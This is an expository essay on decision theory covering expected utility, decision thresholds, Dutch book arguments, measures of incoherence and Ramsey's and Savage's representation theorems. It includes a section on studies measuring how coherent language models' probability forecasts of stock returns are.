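# Degrees of belief as guides to action in decision theory

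## Credence, utility and expected utility

Decision theory studies how an agent should act, or does act, when it doesn't know everything that affects the result. It describes the agent with two kinds of number. A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow is fairly confident that it will. A *utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the standard view is that an agent's beliefs and its desires or values completely determine what it chooses, though the view has critics.

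The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926 and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti in 1931 independently worked out how to treat probability as a person's degree of belief. The statistician Leonard Savage developed the idea into a full theory of choice in 1954, and his way of laying out a decision has been standard since.

Savage's layout has three parts. An *act* is something the agent can choose. A *state* is a way the world might be, outside the agent's control, about which the agent is uncertain. An *outcome* is what results from the act and the state together. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the example of a forager who finds a mushroom and can't tell whether it is a paddy straw, which is delicious, or a death cap, which is deadly. With plausible credences and utilities filled in, the decision looks like this:

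| | Paddy straw (credence 0.8) | Death cap (credence 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | satisfied (+1) | dead (−100) |
| Don't eat | hungry (−1) | hungry (−1) |

The states in a decision table must be independent of the acts. Suppose a student deciding whether to study takes "I will pass" and "I won't pass" as the two states. Not studying is more fun in both columns, so she concludes that there is no point in studying, but this ignores the fact that studying affects whether she passes. The outcomes must also include everything the agent cares about. If a prisoner deciding whether to confess cares what happens to her partner, a table listing only her own years in prison can lead her to the wrong choice. The theory doesn't require her to be selfish, because utilities cover whatever motivates an agent, from hunger to moral principle.

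The laws of probability require that no credence fall below 0, that a certain truth get 1, and that the credence in "A or B", where A and B can't both be true, equal the credence in A plus the credence in B. Credences that obey these laws are *coherent*. The forager's 0.8 and 0.2 are coherent because they add up to 1 and she has ruled out every other kind of mushroom. Conditionalisation is the rule that an agent that becomes certain of some evidence E should change its credence in A to its old credence in A given E, which is P(A and E) divided by P(E).

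The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its utilities across the states, each weighted by the agent's credence in that state. In symbols, for an act a and states s:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

Here P(s) is the credence in state s and u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome that act a produces in that state. For the mushroom:

EU(eat) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2

EU(don't eat) = 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−1) = −1

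Expected utility theory is the claim that a rational agent chooses an act with the highest expected utility, so the forager should leave the mushroom alone, even though she thinks it is probably delicious. ("Expected" is a slightly unfortunate word. Nobody who eats the mushroom will experience −19.2 of anything.)

Ranking outcomes from best to worst isn't always enough to determine what an agent should do, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. A walker with a credence of 0.6 in rain is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose that carrying it has utility 5 whatever the weather, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella then has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 4, so she should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes stays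 the same, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so she should leave it. The spacing between utilities therefore matters, but the zero point and the unit don't, since multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which act has the highest expected utility.

### The decision threshold

Many real decisions involve only two acts and one uncertain proposition. A doctor decides whether to treat a patient for an infection, or a bank decides whether to block a card payment as fraudulent. In such cases the calculation reduces to comparing the agent's credence with a single number.

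Let p be the agent's credence that the condition (infection, fraud) is present. There are two ways to go wrong. The agent can act when the condition is absent, a false positive, at a cost c_FP. Or it can fail to act when the condition is present, a false negative, at a cost c_FN. Each cost is the utility the agent loses compared with the better act in the same state, and both are above zero. Then:

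- Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) · c_FP.
- Not acting has an expected loss of p · c_FN.
- Acting is better when (1 − p) · c_FP < p · c_FN, which rearranges to p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*:

p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Suppose a false positive carries a loss of 1 and a false negative a loss of 10. The threshold p* is then 1/11, or about 0.091, so a credence of 10% justifies acting, because the expected loss is 0.9 from acting and 1.0 from not acting. If both errors carry a loss of 1, the threshold is 0.5. At the same 10% credence, the expected loss is still 0.9 from acting but only 0.1 from not acting, so the agent should not act. For the forager, wrongly refusing a paddy straw carries a loss of 2 and wrongly eating a death cap a loss of 99, so she should refuse any mushroom she thinks is more than about 2% likely to be a death cap.

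An agent can therefore reasonably act as though something were true while believing that it is probably false. This idea is central to Elkan's (2001) account, in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, of how to turn a classifier's probabilities into decisions. In his example, a bank decides whether to approve card payments. Blocking a fraudulent payment is worth 20 dollars to the bank, and blocking a legitimate one costs it 20 dollars in customer annoyance. Approving a legitimate payment earns it 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. For a payment of 1,000 dollars, a wrong refusal leaves the bank 40 dollars worse off than the right decision would, and a wrong approval 1,020 dollars worse off, so the bank should block the payment if the probability of fraud is above a threshold of just under 4%. For a payment of 20 dollars, the threshold is about 34%.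 If the bank is 90% sure that each payment is honest, it should therefore block the 1,000-dollar payment and approve the 20-dollar one.

Even people who know the theory well can overlook that a low credence may justify an act if the possible benefit is large enough. In 1980 John Harsanyi, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, imagined a good policy that would pass only if all 1,000 eligible voters turned out for it. He claimed that a rational voter who cared only about the common good would vote only if reasonably sure that the other 999 would. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recalculates the credence such a voter needs. If each vote reduces social welfare by 1 unit, the policy must add more than 1,000 units to be worth everyone's voting, and a credence of 0.001 that everyone else will vote is then enough.

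In medicine the same calculation is called the threshold model. *The threshold model revisited* traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a decision-maker would be indifferent between treating and not treating. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives this probability as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. This is the same as p*, with H as the loss from a false positive and B as the loss from a false negative.

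The decision depends only on the ratio of the two costs. A doctor's decision has four possible outcomes (sick or healthy, treated or not), each with its own utility, but *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* points out that an analysis with all four utilities is equivalent to one that uses the threshold alone. For the same reason, some apparent errors in the costs are harmless. Elkan criticises the cost table in a published set of German loan data, which assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a defaulter, 1 to turning away a good customer and 0 otherwise. He objects that the two entries for refusal should be equal, because refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant was. He is right if the aim is to add up the bank's money. But under the corrected table (0 for any refusal, a gain of 1 on a good loan, a loss of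 5 on a bad one), the bank should still refuse whenever its credence in default is above 1/6.

The threshold rule does not correct inaccurate credences. Suppose a doctor assigns a 10% chance of infection to each of many patients, and far more than one in ten of them are infected. Her credences are badly calibrated, so she can apply the rule correctly and still fail to treat patients who needed treatment.

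### Advice, prediction and interpretation

So far the theory has served as advice to the forager, who calculates expected utilities from her credences and utilities and acts on the result. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, separates this use from a closely related one, in which an observer judges whether somebody acted rationally. The observer can judge an action rational even if the agent calculated nothing. Someone who never eats wild mushrooms, as a matter of policy, makes the right choice in the example without calculating. If most people are bad at estimating expected utilities, simple rules of this kind might serve them better than the formula.

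Economists and psychologists also use the theory for prediction. The observer starts with an estimate of the agent's credences and utilities, works out which act has the highest expected utility, and sees whether the agent picks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility accepts that the theory makes faulty predictions in many real-life situations, but adds that this doesn't settle how people *should* decide. *How do physicians decide to treat* likewise evaluates the threshold model empirically, as an account of what physicians do. A theory used in this way has to predict choices correctly, but it need not describe what goes on in anyone's head.

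Interpretation works backwards from an agent's choice to her beliefs and desires. Suppose a doctor prescribes antibiotics for a sore throat. If she is maximising expected utility, her credence in a bacterial infection is at or above her threshold for prescribing, but that threshold depends on how bad she considers each possible error. She might think infection likely and regard a missed infection and a needless prescription as equally bad. Or she might think infection unlikely, say 15%, but regard missing it as ten times worse than prescribing needlessly. Her choice is consistent with both explanations. Observing more of her choices would narrow the possibilities, and much of the theory of credence is about how far they can be narrowed.

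There is a tension between these last two uses. Prediction can show that expected utility theory is wrong about an agent, since the agent may do something else, whereas interpretation assumes that the theory is at least roughly true of the agent and uses it to infer beliefs and desires from actions. The philosopher Donald Davidson, who called this project "radical interpretation", thought that nobody could make such inferences without assuming some rational connection between beliefs, desires and actions. Thoma reports that David Lewis took expected utility theory to capture the connection Davidson had in mind. That seems a fair starting point, but an interpreter who is free to pick a new credence to fit each new choice can make sense of any behaviour. The credences explain something only if those inferred from one set of choices also fit another.

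### Cause or summary

The rest of the discussion depends on whether a credence causes an agent's choices, and so explains them, or is a summary of those choices.

Thoma calls the two positions realism and constructivism. Realists hold that credences and utilities are real psychological quantities, strengths of belief and desire, which an agent has whether or not it acts on them sensibly. Constructivists treat them as a convenient way to describe preferences. They justify this with representation theorems, which prove that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility for some credences and utilities.

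Realists and constructivists describe odd behaviour differently. If the forager eats the mushroom, a realist can say that she has a credence of 0.2 in its being a death cap, that she very much wants to live, and that she has acted irrationally given both. A constructivist must say either that her preferences as a whole fit some other credences and utilities, with a lower credence in death cap or a milder dislike of dying, or that they break the conditions of the theorem, in which case she has no credences or utilities. The two also interpret the advice to maximise expected utility differently. For the realist it is an instruction about how to use one's beliefs to pursue one's ends, though it helps only agents who can tell what their own credences are. For the constructivist it amounts to "have preferences that satisfy the conditions", so it requires nothing more of an agent whose preferences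 already satisfy them.

Realists about degrees of belief must say what a degree of belief is. One obvious candidate is a feeling of conviction, stronger for some propositions than for others. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* rejects this because it is hard to see why the intensity of a feeling should guide choice in the way expected utility theory requires, or why it should respond to evidence. The book proposes defining strength of belief at least partly by the choices it disposes, or ought to dispose, an agent to make. Ramsey appears to have been drawn to both positions. The archive summary of his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* says the note replaces the psychological reading of probability in his earlier essay with one on which probability is a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

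The link between credence and choice doesn't by itself show that the constructivist is right. The textbook compares credence with mass. No numbers are written inside a lump of iron, the kilogram is a convention, and people know about mass only through what heavy things do, such as tipping a balance. Yet mass is real, and it explains why the balance tips. It can explain this because a mass measured on a balance also predicts how hard the lump will be to push. If credence is like mass, a credence measured in one decision should carry over to decisions with quite different stakes, and evidence that changes it should shift all of those decisions together. A constructivist can reply that one set of numbers covering all of an agent's preferences makes the agent easier to understand, whether or not the numbers measure something real. But numbers fitted to past choices aren't guaranteed to predict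 the next one.

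## Measuring credence by betting

If a credence is at least partly a disposition to choose, then offering somebody a suitable choice should reveal what her credence is. Ramsey and de Finetti both used bets for this purpose. Take a bet that pays £1 if it rains at noon tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. By the lights of someone with credence x in rain, its expected payoff is x · £1 + (1 − x) · £0 = £x. If money is all she cares about, she should buy the bet at any price below £x and sell it at any price above. (To sell a bet is to take the money now and pay out £1 if it rains.)

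The betting account reverses this reasoning, defining an agent's credence in A as the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if A is true and 0 otherwise. This price also determines her price for a bet against A, because selling a bet on rain for x leaves her with the same money, whether or not it rains, as buying a bet on no rain for 1 − x.

De Finetti identified a person's credence with the price she will pay for a bet, so the credence can't also be the reason she pays that price. A more modest view treats the price as a measurement of her credence, which is separate from the price, and allows that the measurement can be inaccurate.

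### Dutch books and de Finetti's theorem

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. According to the betting account, she will pay £0.60 for a bet on each that pays £1 if it wins. She spends £1.20 and exactly one bet wins, so she loses £0.20 whatever the weather. If her credence in each is 0.4, a bookie can buy both bets from her for £0.80, and she must then pay out £1. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if her prices for the two bets add up to £1.

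These pairs of bets are called *Dutch books*. Each bet is fair by the agent's own credences, but together they lose her money whatever happens. Nobody seems to know why they are called Dutch. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, the philosopher Hájek finds the phrase in print by 1955, while Ramsey in 1926 wrote only of "a book being made against you".

A bookie can exploit violations of the other laws of probability in the same way. Someone with a credence above 1 will pay more than £1 for a bet that can return at most £1. Someone with a negative credence will pay a bookie to take a bet from her that can only lose her more money. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of an agent with credences of 0.4 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.5 in "A or B", where A and B can't both be true. She buys bets on A and on B for £0.60 in total and sells a bet on "A or B" for £0.50. The two bets she buys are together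 equivalent to the one she sells, so she loses £0.10 whether A, B or neither is true.

De Finetti's theorem states that a finite set of credences is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. The examples above indicate how to prove that incoherent credences always permit a Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that coherent credences never permit one. Each bet that a coherent agent makes at her own price has an expected payoff of zero by her credences. Expected payoffs add up, so any combination of such bets also has an expected payoff of zero. A combination that lost money in every state would have a negative expected payoff, so she must avoid a loss in at least one state.

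The case for coherence also needs the converse, which is easy to overlook. Hájek points out that everyone who breaks the laws of probability will eventually die, but that this is no reason to obey them, because everyone who obeys them will die too.

Bets can also fix conditional credences. A conditional bet on A given B pays 1 if both are true and 0 if only B is true, and the buyer gets her money back if B is false. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in B and 0.2 in "A and B" must price this bet at 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 to be safe from a Dutch book. The philosopher David Lewis extended the argument to learning. Suppose this agent will move to a credence of 0.6 in A if she learns B, where conditionalisation requires 0.4. A bookie who knows this can proceed as follows:

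- Today he buys two bets from her. One costs him £0.20 and pays £1 if A and B are both true. The other costs him £0.30 and pays £0.60 if B is false. She now has £0.50 of his money.
- If B turns out false, she owes him £0.60 and has lost £0.10.
- If B turns out true, he sells her a bet on A for £0.60, which puts her £0.10 down. If A is true she collects £1 from him and owes him £1, and if A is false neither pays the other anything.

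She loses £0.10 in every case. Fewer philosophers accept this as proof that she is irrational, though, because her prices are inconsistent only across time. David Christensen compared her to a married couple whose opinions differ. A bookie could make a Dutch book against the couple jointly, yet neither spouse need be irrational.

### A measure of incoherence

The theorem classifies credences only as coherent or incoherent, but an agent whose credences in rain and no rain add up to 1.001 is surely better off than one whose credences add up to 1.2. The size of the sure loss is a natural measure of how incoherent the credences are. Without a limit on the stakes, however, the bookie could double that loss by doubling every bet, so the measure has to be loss per unit staked.

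Take events E₁ to Eₙ with stated probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and list the states that these events distinguish. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i is true in state j and 0 if it isn't. The bookie chooses a stake bᵢ for each event, positive if he buys the bet and negative if he sells it. His net profit in state j is Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ). The measure is the largest profit he can guarantee:

L(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

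This is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. It maximises the guaranteed profit, v, under the constraint that the profit in every state is at least v. Standard software solves it exactly.

L(p) also equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, where the distance between two sets is the largest gap on any single event. For any coherent probabilities q for the same events, the bookie's expected profit under q is Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ), which is at most the largest gap between q and p because his stakes total at most 1. His guaranteed profit can't exceed this expected profit, so it can't exceed the distance from p to the nearest coherent probabilities. The minimax theorem of game theory shows that he can always reach this limit. In the rain example, the nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, a distance of 0.1, and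 the bookie makes £0.20 on two bets of £1 each, or 0.1 per unit staked.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, credits this equivalence to Schervish and colleagues in 2002 and to De Bona and Finger in 2015. He also notes a limit on its use. Ten logically unrelated propositions already give 1,024 possible states, and checking whether credences in logically connected propositions are coherent is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. An agent with many beliefs could therefore be incoherent and have no practical way of finding out.

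### Dutch books against language models

The measure doesn't require anyone to know how events turned out, or even to place a bet. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied it to forecasts of stock returns by fifteen language models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They took 100 stock-days (a stock on a particular date) from the second half of 2025. In the basic version, they gave a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, without its name, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Four ranges, with boundaries at minus one, zero and plus one standard deviation, give 14 events, alone or combined, that are neither impossible nor certain. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model had no access to its other answers.

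In one especially incoherent set of answers, the probabilities were 0.4000 for the range just below zero, 0.3833 for the range just above zero and 0.8167 for the two ranges together. The parts add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 short of the whole. If a bookie buys a third of a unit of the bet on each part and sells a third of a unit of the bet on the whole, the payouts cancel whatever the stock does, and he keeps a third of 0.0334, or about 0.011. Raising both parts by 0.011 and lowering the whole by the same amount would make the three answers agree.

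Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers, of which 345,500 came from GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. It had looked unusually coherent in early trials and turned out to be the most coherent of the fifteen models, with a mean guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. The mean for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, was 0.199, nearly a hundred times as much. The profit also measures how far the answers are from being coherent. On average, GPT-OSS-120B's answers could be made coherent by moving each one by at most about 0.2 percentage points, which would seldom carry a probability across a decision threshold. Mistral Small's would need corrections of up to about 20 points, which could easily change a decision. Rounding can produce a profit of at most 0.00005, so it explains almost none of this incoherence.

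The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between forecast and result, ran from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although some of the models may have seen the actual returns in training, which would inflate their measured accuracy. A forecaster can also be perfectly coherent but inaccurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow.

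Logically linked questions made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar showed it two stocks and added questions about both at once, the mean guaranteed profit was 0.0024 higher than with questions about each stock separately. Adding questions can never reduce the largest guaranteed profit, so some rise was expected. They therefore also compared sets of equal size, where one set contained all the joint events that make up a single event and the other contained scattered joint events. The model's answers to the linked sets were still more incoherent, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

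Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect and, in the worst cases, raised incoherence about tenfold. The experimenters added a note from the person asking, for instance that she had drunk coffee that morning or that her phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes made the answers significantly less coherent. In one of the most damaging, she admitted to knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Such a note could cause incoherence by pulling the answer towards 70% both for an event and for its opposite, so that the two answers add up to more than 1.

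None of this establishes what the models believe. Andrews and Sarkar describe coherence as a property of answers, which may or may not correspond to beliefs, and the bookie in their study is only a calculation. Their caution is warranted because GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when it got all 14 questions in one prompt. Perhaps it has a coherent set of credences that isolated questions measure poorly. Or perhaps it has no settled credences about these returns and produces numbers on request, making them add up when the questions appear together. Random variation doesn't explain the difference between isolated and combined questions, since 95% of its answers to isolated questions were identical in all five repetitions.

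Dragonevskiy found a related problem in smaller models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their answers were close to coherent when the question format stayed the same, but he could combine bets that exploited differences between formats, and between a claim and its negation, to guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. If a model's price for a proposition depends on the question format, then on the betting account the model has either several credences in that proposition or none.

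### Objections and replies

Even when people do bet, their prices can misrepresent their credences, most obviously because utility isn't proportional to money. Suppose someone has £1.50, the bus home costs £1.70, and the alternative is a 50-minute walk through the rain. A stranger offers to take her £1.50 and toss a coin, paying her £1.70 if it lands heads. She would be sensible to accept even if she thinks the coin is fair. But she would be paying about 88p for each pound of the prize, so on the betting account her credence in heads is at least 0.88. Prices can also be too low. Someone who owns only £1, and whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth, should refuse to pay even 40p for a £1 bet on something she considers 50% likely.

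De Finetti's remedy was to keep the stakes small, but Ramsey had already noticed that people may be reluctant "to bother with trifles". The obvious alternative is to set the stakes in utility instead of money, but Hájek doubts that this makes the argument work. Theorists usually define utility through a representation theorem, which also supplies coherent credences, so anyone who has the theorem hardly needs the Dutch book argument.

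Offering a bet can also change the belief it is meant to measure. I may be nearly certain that I won't buy any bets today, but I shouldn't pay even 10p for a £1 bet on that, because buying the bet makes me lose it. To take a less contrived case, if a stranger at a racecourse offers generous odds against a horse, I may well suspect that he knows something about it. Rabinowicz and Eriksson make the general point in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* that whether an agent accepts a bet on A depends on the credence she would have when faced with the offer, which may differ from the one she has now.

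*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* replies by setting such propositions aside and considering only stable ones, where the agent's credence doesn't depend on which bets she makes. The book argues that if rationality requires coherence for stable propositions, it must require coherence for all propositions, since the laws of probability shouldn't vary with the subject matter. That seems a reasonable defence of coherence, but it doesn't save the betting account as a definition of credence, because people clearly have credences about what they will do today and the account gets those wrong.

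An agent might also accept each bet on its own but refuse to take them all together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes someone with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus. He might happily risk 2 dollars on either of two equally attractive bets for a chance to win enough to buy a magazine, but he won't take both and risk having to walk home. The Dutch book for "A or B" needs three bets, and *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* observes that an incoherent agent who looks at the net result of all her transactions has no clear reason to make all three. Paying in utility solves the bus fare problem only if the utilities of separate bets add up, which a critic of the argument needn't grant.

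Even if an agent values every bet at exactly its expected payoff, a possible sure loss doesn't obviously reveal a defect in her beliefs. She may never meet a bookie, and if she does she can decline to bet. A generous bookie could even take the other side of every bet and give her a sure gain. Hájek answers this last point by assuming that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent agent will then also take a sure gain when somebody offers one, so incoherence brings no special advantage. But incoherence could still be imprudent without being irrational. Christensen imagined a Bayesian Thought Police who torture anyone whose credences are incoherent. Their existence would give people an excellent practical reason to be coherent, but it wouldn't show that incoherent beliefs are irrational as beliefs.

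Ramsey objected to incoherence not because the agent would lose money but because her choices would depend on the form in which she met her options, "which would be absurd". The philosopher Brad Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency", giving two different valuations to the same thing. The stock forecasts fit this description well if we treat the model's answers as valuations. A pair of bets on the two ranges pays exactly what a single bet on the combined range pays, but the answers imply a value of 0.7833 for the pair and 0.8167 for the single bet. On this reading, the bookie only serves to make the inconsistency visible, and it doesn't matter whether he exists or whether anyone would bet with him.

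This reply works better for some kinds of incoherence than for others. Someone who doesn't know that mathematicians have proved Fermat's Last Theorem may have a credence of 0.9 in it. If the laws of probability require a credence of 1 in every mathematical truth, she is incoherent, and a bookie could profit from her. But she hasn't given the same bet two different values, and given what she knows, 0.9 may well be a better credence than 1. A standard of coherence that she fails can only be an ideal for agents that see every logical consequence at once.

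*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* tries to connect the sure loss to belief more directly. For any agent with incoherent credences in stable propositions, we can imagine a counterpart who has exactly the same beliefs, wants only money, values each extra pound equally and always maximises expected utility. The counterpart will accept a Dutch book, which is irrational for someone who wants only money. Her desires are odd but consistent, and her way of choosing is correct, so the fault must lie in her beliefs. Since desires shouldn't affect whether beliefs are rational, the original agent's identical beliefs are irrational too.

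The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Christensen, in a similar argument, blames an agent's beliefs for a fault in the combination of its beliefs and preferences. Credences set prices only together with preferences and a rule for valuing bets by their expected payoff, and it isn't clear why an agent with incoherent credences must follow that rule. This objection seems to me to limit what the argument proves about belief in general, but it has less force for credences used to guide action. If an agent values its options by weighting payoffs with its credences, incoherent credences will lead it to put two different values on the same prospect. An agent whose credences had no influence on its choices could break the laws of probability without ever putting two values on the same prospect.

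## Deriving credences from preferences

A single betting price reflects an agent's utilities as well as her credences, but a large enough pattern of preferences sometimes makes it possible to separate the two. The four best-known methods derive both her credences and her utilities from her preferences. Each has a representation theorem stating the conditions that her preferences must meet.

### Ramsey's method

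In 1926 Ramsey sketched a method for working out someone's credences from her choices, on the assumption that people roughly maximise expected utility. He omitted most of the proof, remarking that a full version would be like calculating a result to seven decimal places when it is valid only to two. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, reconstructs the missing steps.

The observer begins by looking for an *ethically neutral* proposition, one whose truth makes no difference to how much the agent values anything else. For most people, "there is a dust storm on Mars today" would do. The agent must also believe this proposition, N, to degree one half, which the observer can check from her preferences. Take two outcomes X and Y, where she prefers X, and offer her a choice between "X if N is true, Y if it is false" and "Y if N is true, X if it is false". If she is indifferent,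 and b is her credence in N, then:

b · u(X) + (1 − b) · u(Y) = b · u(Y) + (1 − b) · u(X)

This rearranges to (2b − 1) · (u(X) − u(Y)) = 0. Since she prefers X to Y, u(X) − u(Y) isn't 0, so b must be 0.5.

The observer can now measure utilities. Suppose she is indifferent between "A if N, D if not" and "B if N, C if not". Each outcome has a weight of one half, so the credences cancel and u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). Going from B to A is therefore worth as much to her as going from D to C. Similarly, an outcome that she values as much as an even chance of A or B must lie halfway between them in utility. By finding midpoints, and then midpoints between those, the observer can make the scale as fine as necessary.

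Credences in other propositions come last. If she is indifferent between Z for certain and "X if P, Y if not", then:

credence in P = (u(Z) − u(Y)) / (u(X) − u(Y))

Take someone who is unsure whether the Nile is longer than the Amazon, and who cares about the answer only when there is money on it. Give £0 a utility of 0 and £100 a utility of 1. Suppose the observer finds that:

- She is indifferent between £36 for certain and an even chance of £100 or nothing, so £36 has utility 0.5.
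- She is indifferent between £65 for certain and an even chance of £100 or £36, so £65 has utility 0.75.
- She is indifferent between £65 for certain and a bet that pays £100 if the Nile is longer and nothing if it isn't.

Her credence that the Nile is longer is therefore (0.75 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0.75. Calculating it directly from the amounts of money would have given 0.65.

An observer can test this figure against her other choices. Suppose £82 is her midpoint between £65 and £100, with utility 0.875. She should then be indifferent between £82 for certain and a bet that pays £100 if the Nile is longer and £36 if it isn't, because the credence implied by that indifference, (0.875 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), is also 0.75. If she values that bet at £90, no single credence fits both choices. Ramsey's definition assumes that the credence is the same whichever outcomes the observer uses.

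Bradley sets out seven axioms for the method. Some require consistency: the agent's preferences must be complete (for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if she prefers f to g and g to h, she prefers f to h), and the observer's choice of neutral proposition must not matter. Others guarantee that the outcomes the observer needs exist, such as a midpoint between any two. Under these axioms, the agent's utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Changing either doesn't affect ratios of utility differences, so her credences are unique.

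The weak point is the assumption that there are ethically neutral propositions. Even "the next card will be an ace" matters to someone who will win a prize if it is, so Bradley requires only that the neutral proposition N make no difference to the value of other propositions, leaving gambles aside. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, sees no good reason to believe that neutral propositions exist and, on some definitions, sees good reason to believe that they can't. He proves several theorems in Ramsey's style that don't require them.

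Another difficulty is that Ramsey's outcomes are entire courses of the world. He imagined an experimenter with "the power of the Almighty" who could offer such outcomes and had convinced the subject of this. Richard Jeffrey objected that convincing her would drastically change the beliefs the experimenter wanted to measure. Ramsey had made much the same complaint about betting. Elliott reports Bradley's remedy, which is to ask her to choose as if the options were available.

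### Savage's theorem

Ramsey measured utilities first and used them to find credences. Savage worked in the opposite order, starting with a ranking of events by how likely the agent considers them. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains.

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, supposes that the agent has preferences over every act, where an act can be any assignment of outcomes to states. That includes constant acts, which produce the same outcome in every state. He imposes six axioms:

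- **P1.** Her preferences over acts are complete and transitive.
- **P2.** If two acts have the same outcomes whenever B is false, her preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared outcomes are.
- **P3.** Her preference between two outcomes stays the same given any event that she doesn't regard as virtually impossible.
- **P4.** Which of two events she would rather stake a prize on doesn't depend on the prize.
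- **P5.** She isn't indifferent between all outcomes.
- **P6.** If she prefers g to f, she can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing the outcome of f or of g on any one of them, to anything at all, leaves her still preferring g.

(Acts with infinitely many possible outcomes need a seventh, technical axiom.)

P2 is the formal version of the *sure-thing principle*. Savage introduces the principle with a businessman who is wondering whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he concludes that he should buy. In full, the principle has two parts:

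- If the agent wouldn't prefer f to g knowing that B is true, and wouldn't prefer f to g knowing that B is false, then she doesn't prefer f to g.
- If she would definitely prefer g to f knowing that B is true, and wouldn't prefer f to g knowing that B is false, then she definitely prefers g to f, provided that she doesn't regard B as virtually impossible.

Savage didn't adopt this wording as an axiom because it relies on undefined notions of knowledge and possibility. P2 mentions only preferences between acts:

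| | B true | B false |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

If two options have the same outcome in some circumstances, a person's preference between them shouldn't depend on what that shared outcome is. Suppose she can choose either a theatre ticket if it rains or £20 if it rains, and she gets £5 with either option if it stays dry. If she prefers the option with the ticket, raising the £5 to £500 shouldn't change her mind, because she would get the £500 with either option. Savage knew of no other principle of decision, except possibly P1, that people accept so readily, though many of the same people violate it in choice problems devised by Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg.

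Savage uses an example to show how preferences reveal which event an agent considers more likely. A man has taken a brown egg and a white egg from his icebox, and someone offers him a dollar if he picks one and it turns out to be good. Either way, he will also get two good eggs in exchange for his own, so his choice affects only whether he gets the dollar. If he picks the brown egg, he considers it more likely to be good. P4 implies that he would make the same choice for a penny.

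In general, an agent considers A more likely than B if she would rather win a prize when A occurs than win the same prize when B occurs. An observer needn't know how much she values the prize, because it is the same in both cases. Savage distrusted the easier method of asking her which event she thinks more likely. If her opinion affected only her answers to such questions, it would be irrelevant to a theory of decision. If it also affected her other behaviour, an observer could in principle test it by watching that behaviour.

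The first five axioms ensure that this ranking of events resembles a ranking by probability. It is complete and transitive, and no event ranks below an impossible one. If an event C overlaps with neither A nor B, adding C to both doesn't change their order, since the bets on A and B then both also win if C occurs. But Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that some rankings of finitely many events have all these properties and still match no set of probabilities.

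Numerical credences come from comparisons with events that the agent considers equally likely. Suppose she will toss a coin three times and regards the eight possible sequences as equally likely. Any probabilities that fit her ranking must give each sequence 1/8. For the same prize, she prefers betting on rain to betting on any five of the sequences, but not to betting on six. Her credence in rain is therefore above 5/8 (0.625) and at most 6/8 (0.75). A fourth toss gives 16 sequences, and comparing rain with 11 of them shows whether her credence is above or below 0.6875. Each further toss halves the interval. After ten tosses it is less than 0.001 wide, and in the limit only one number is left.

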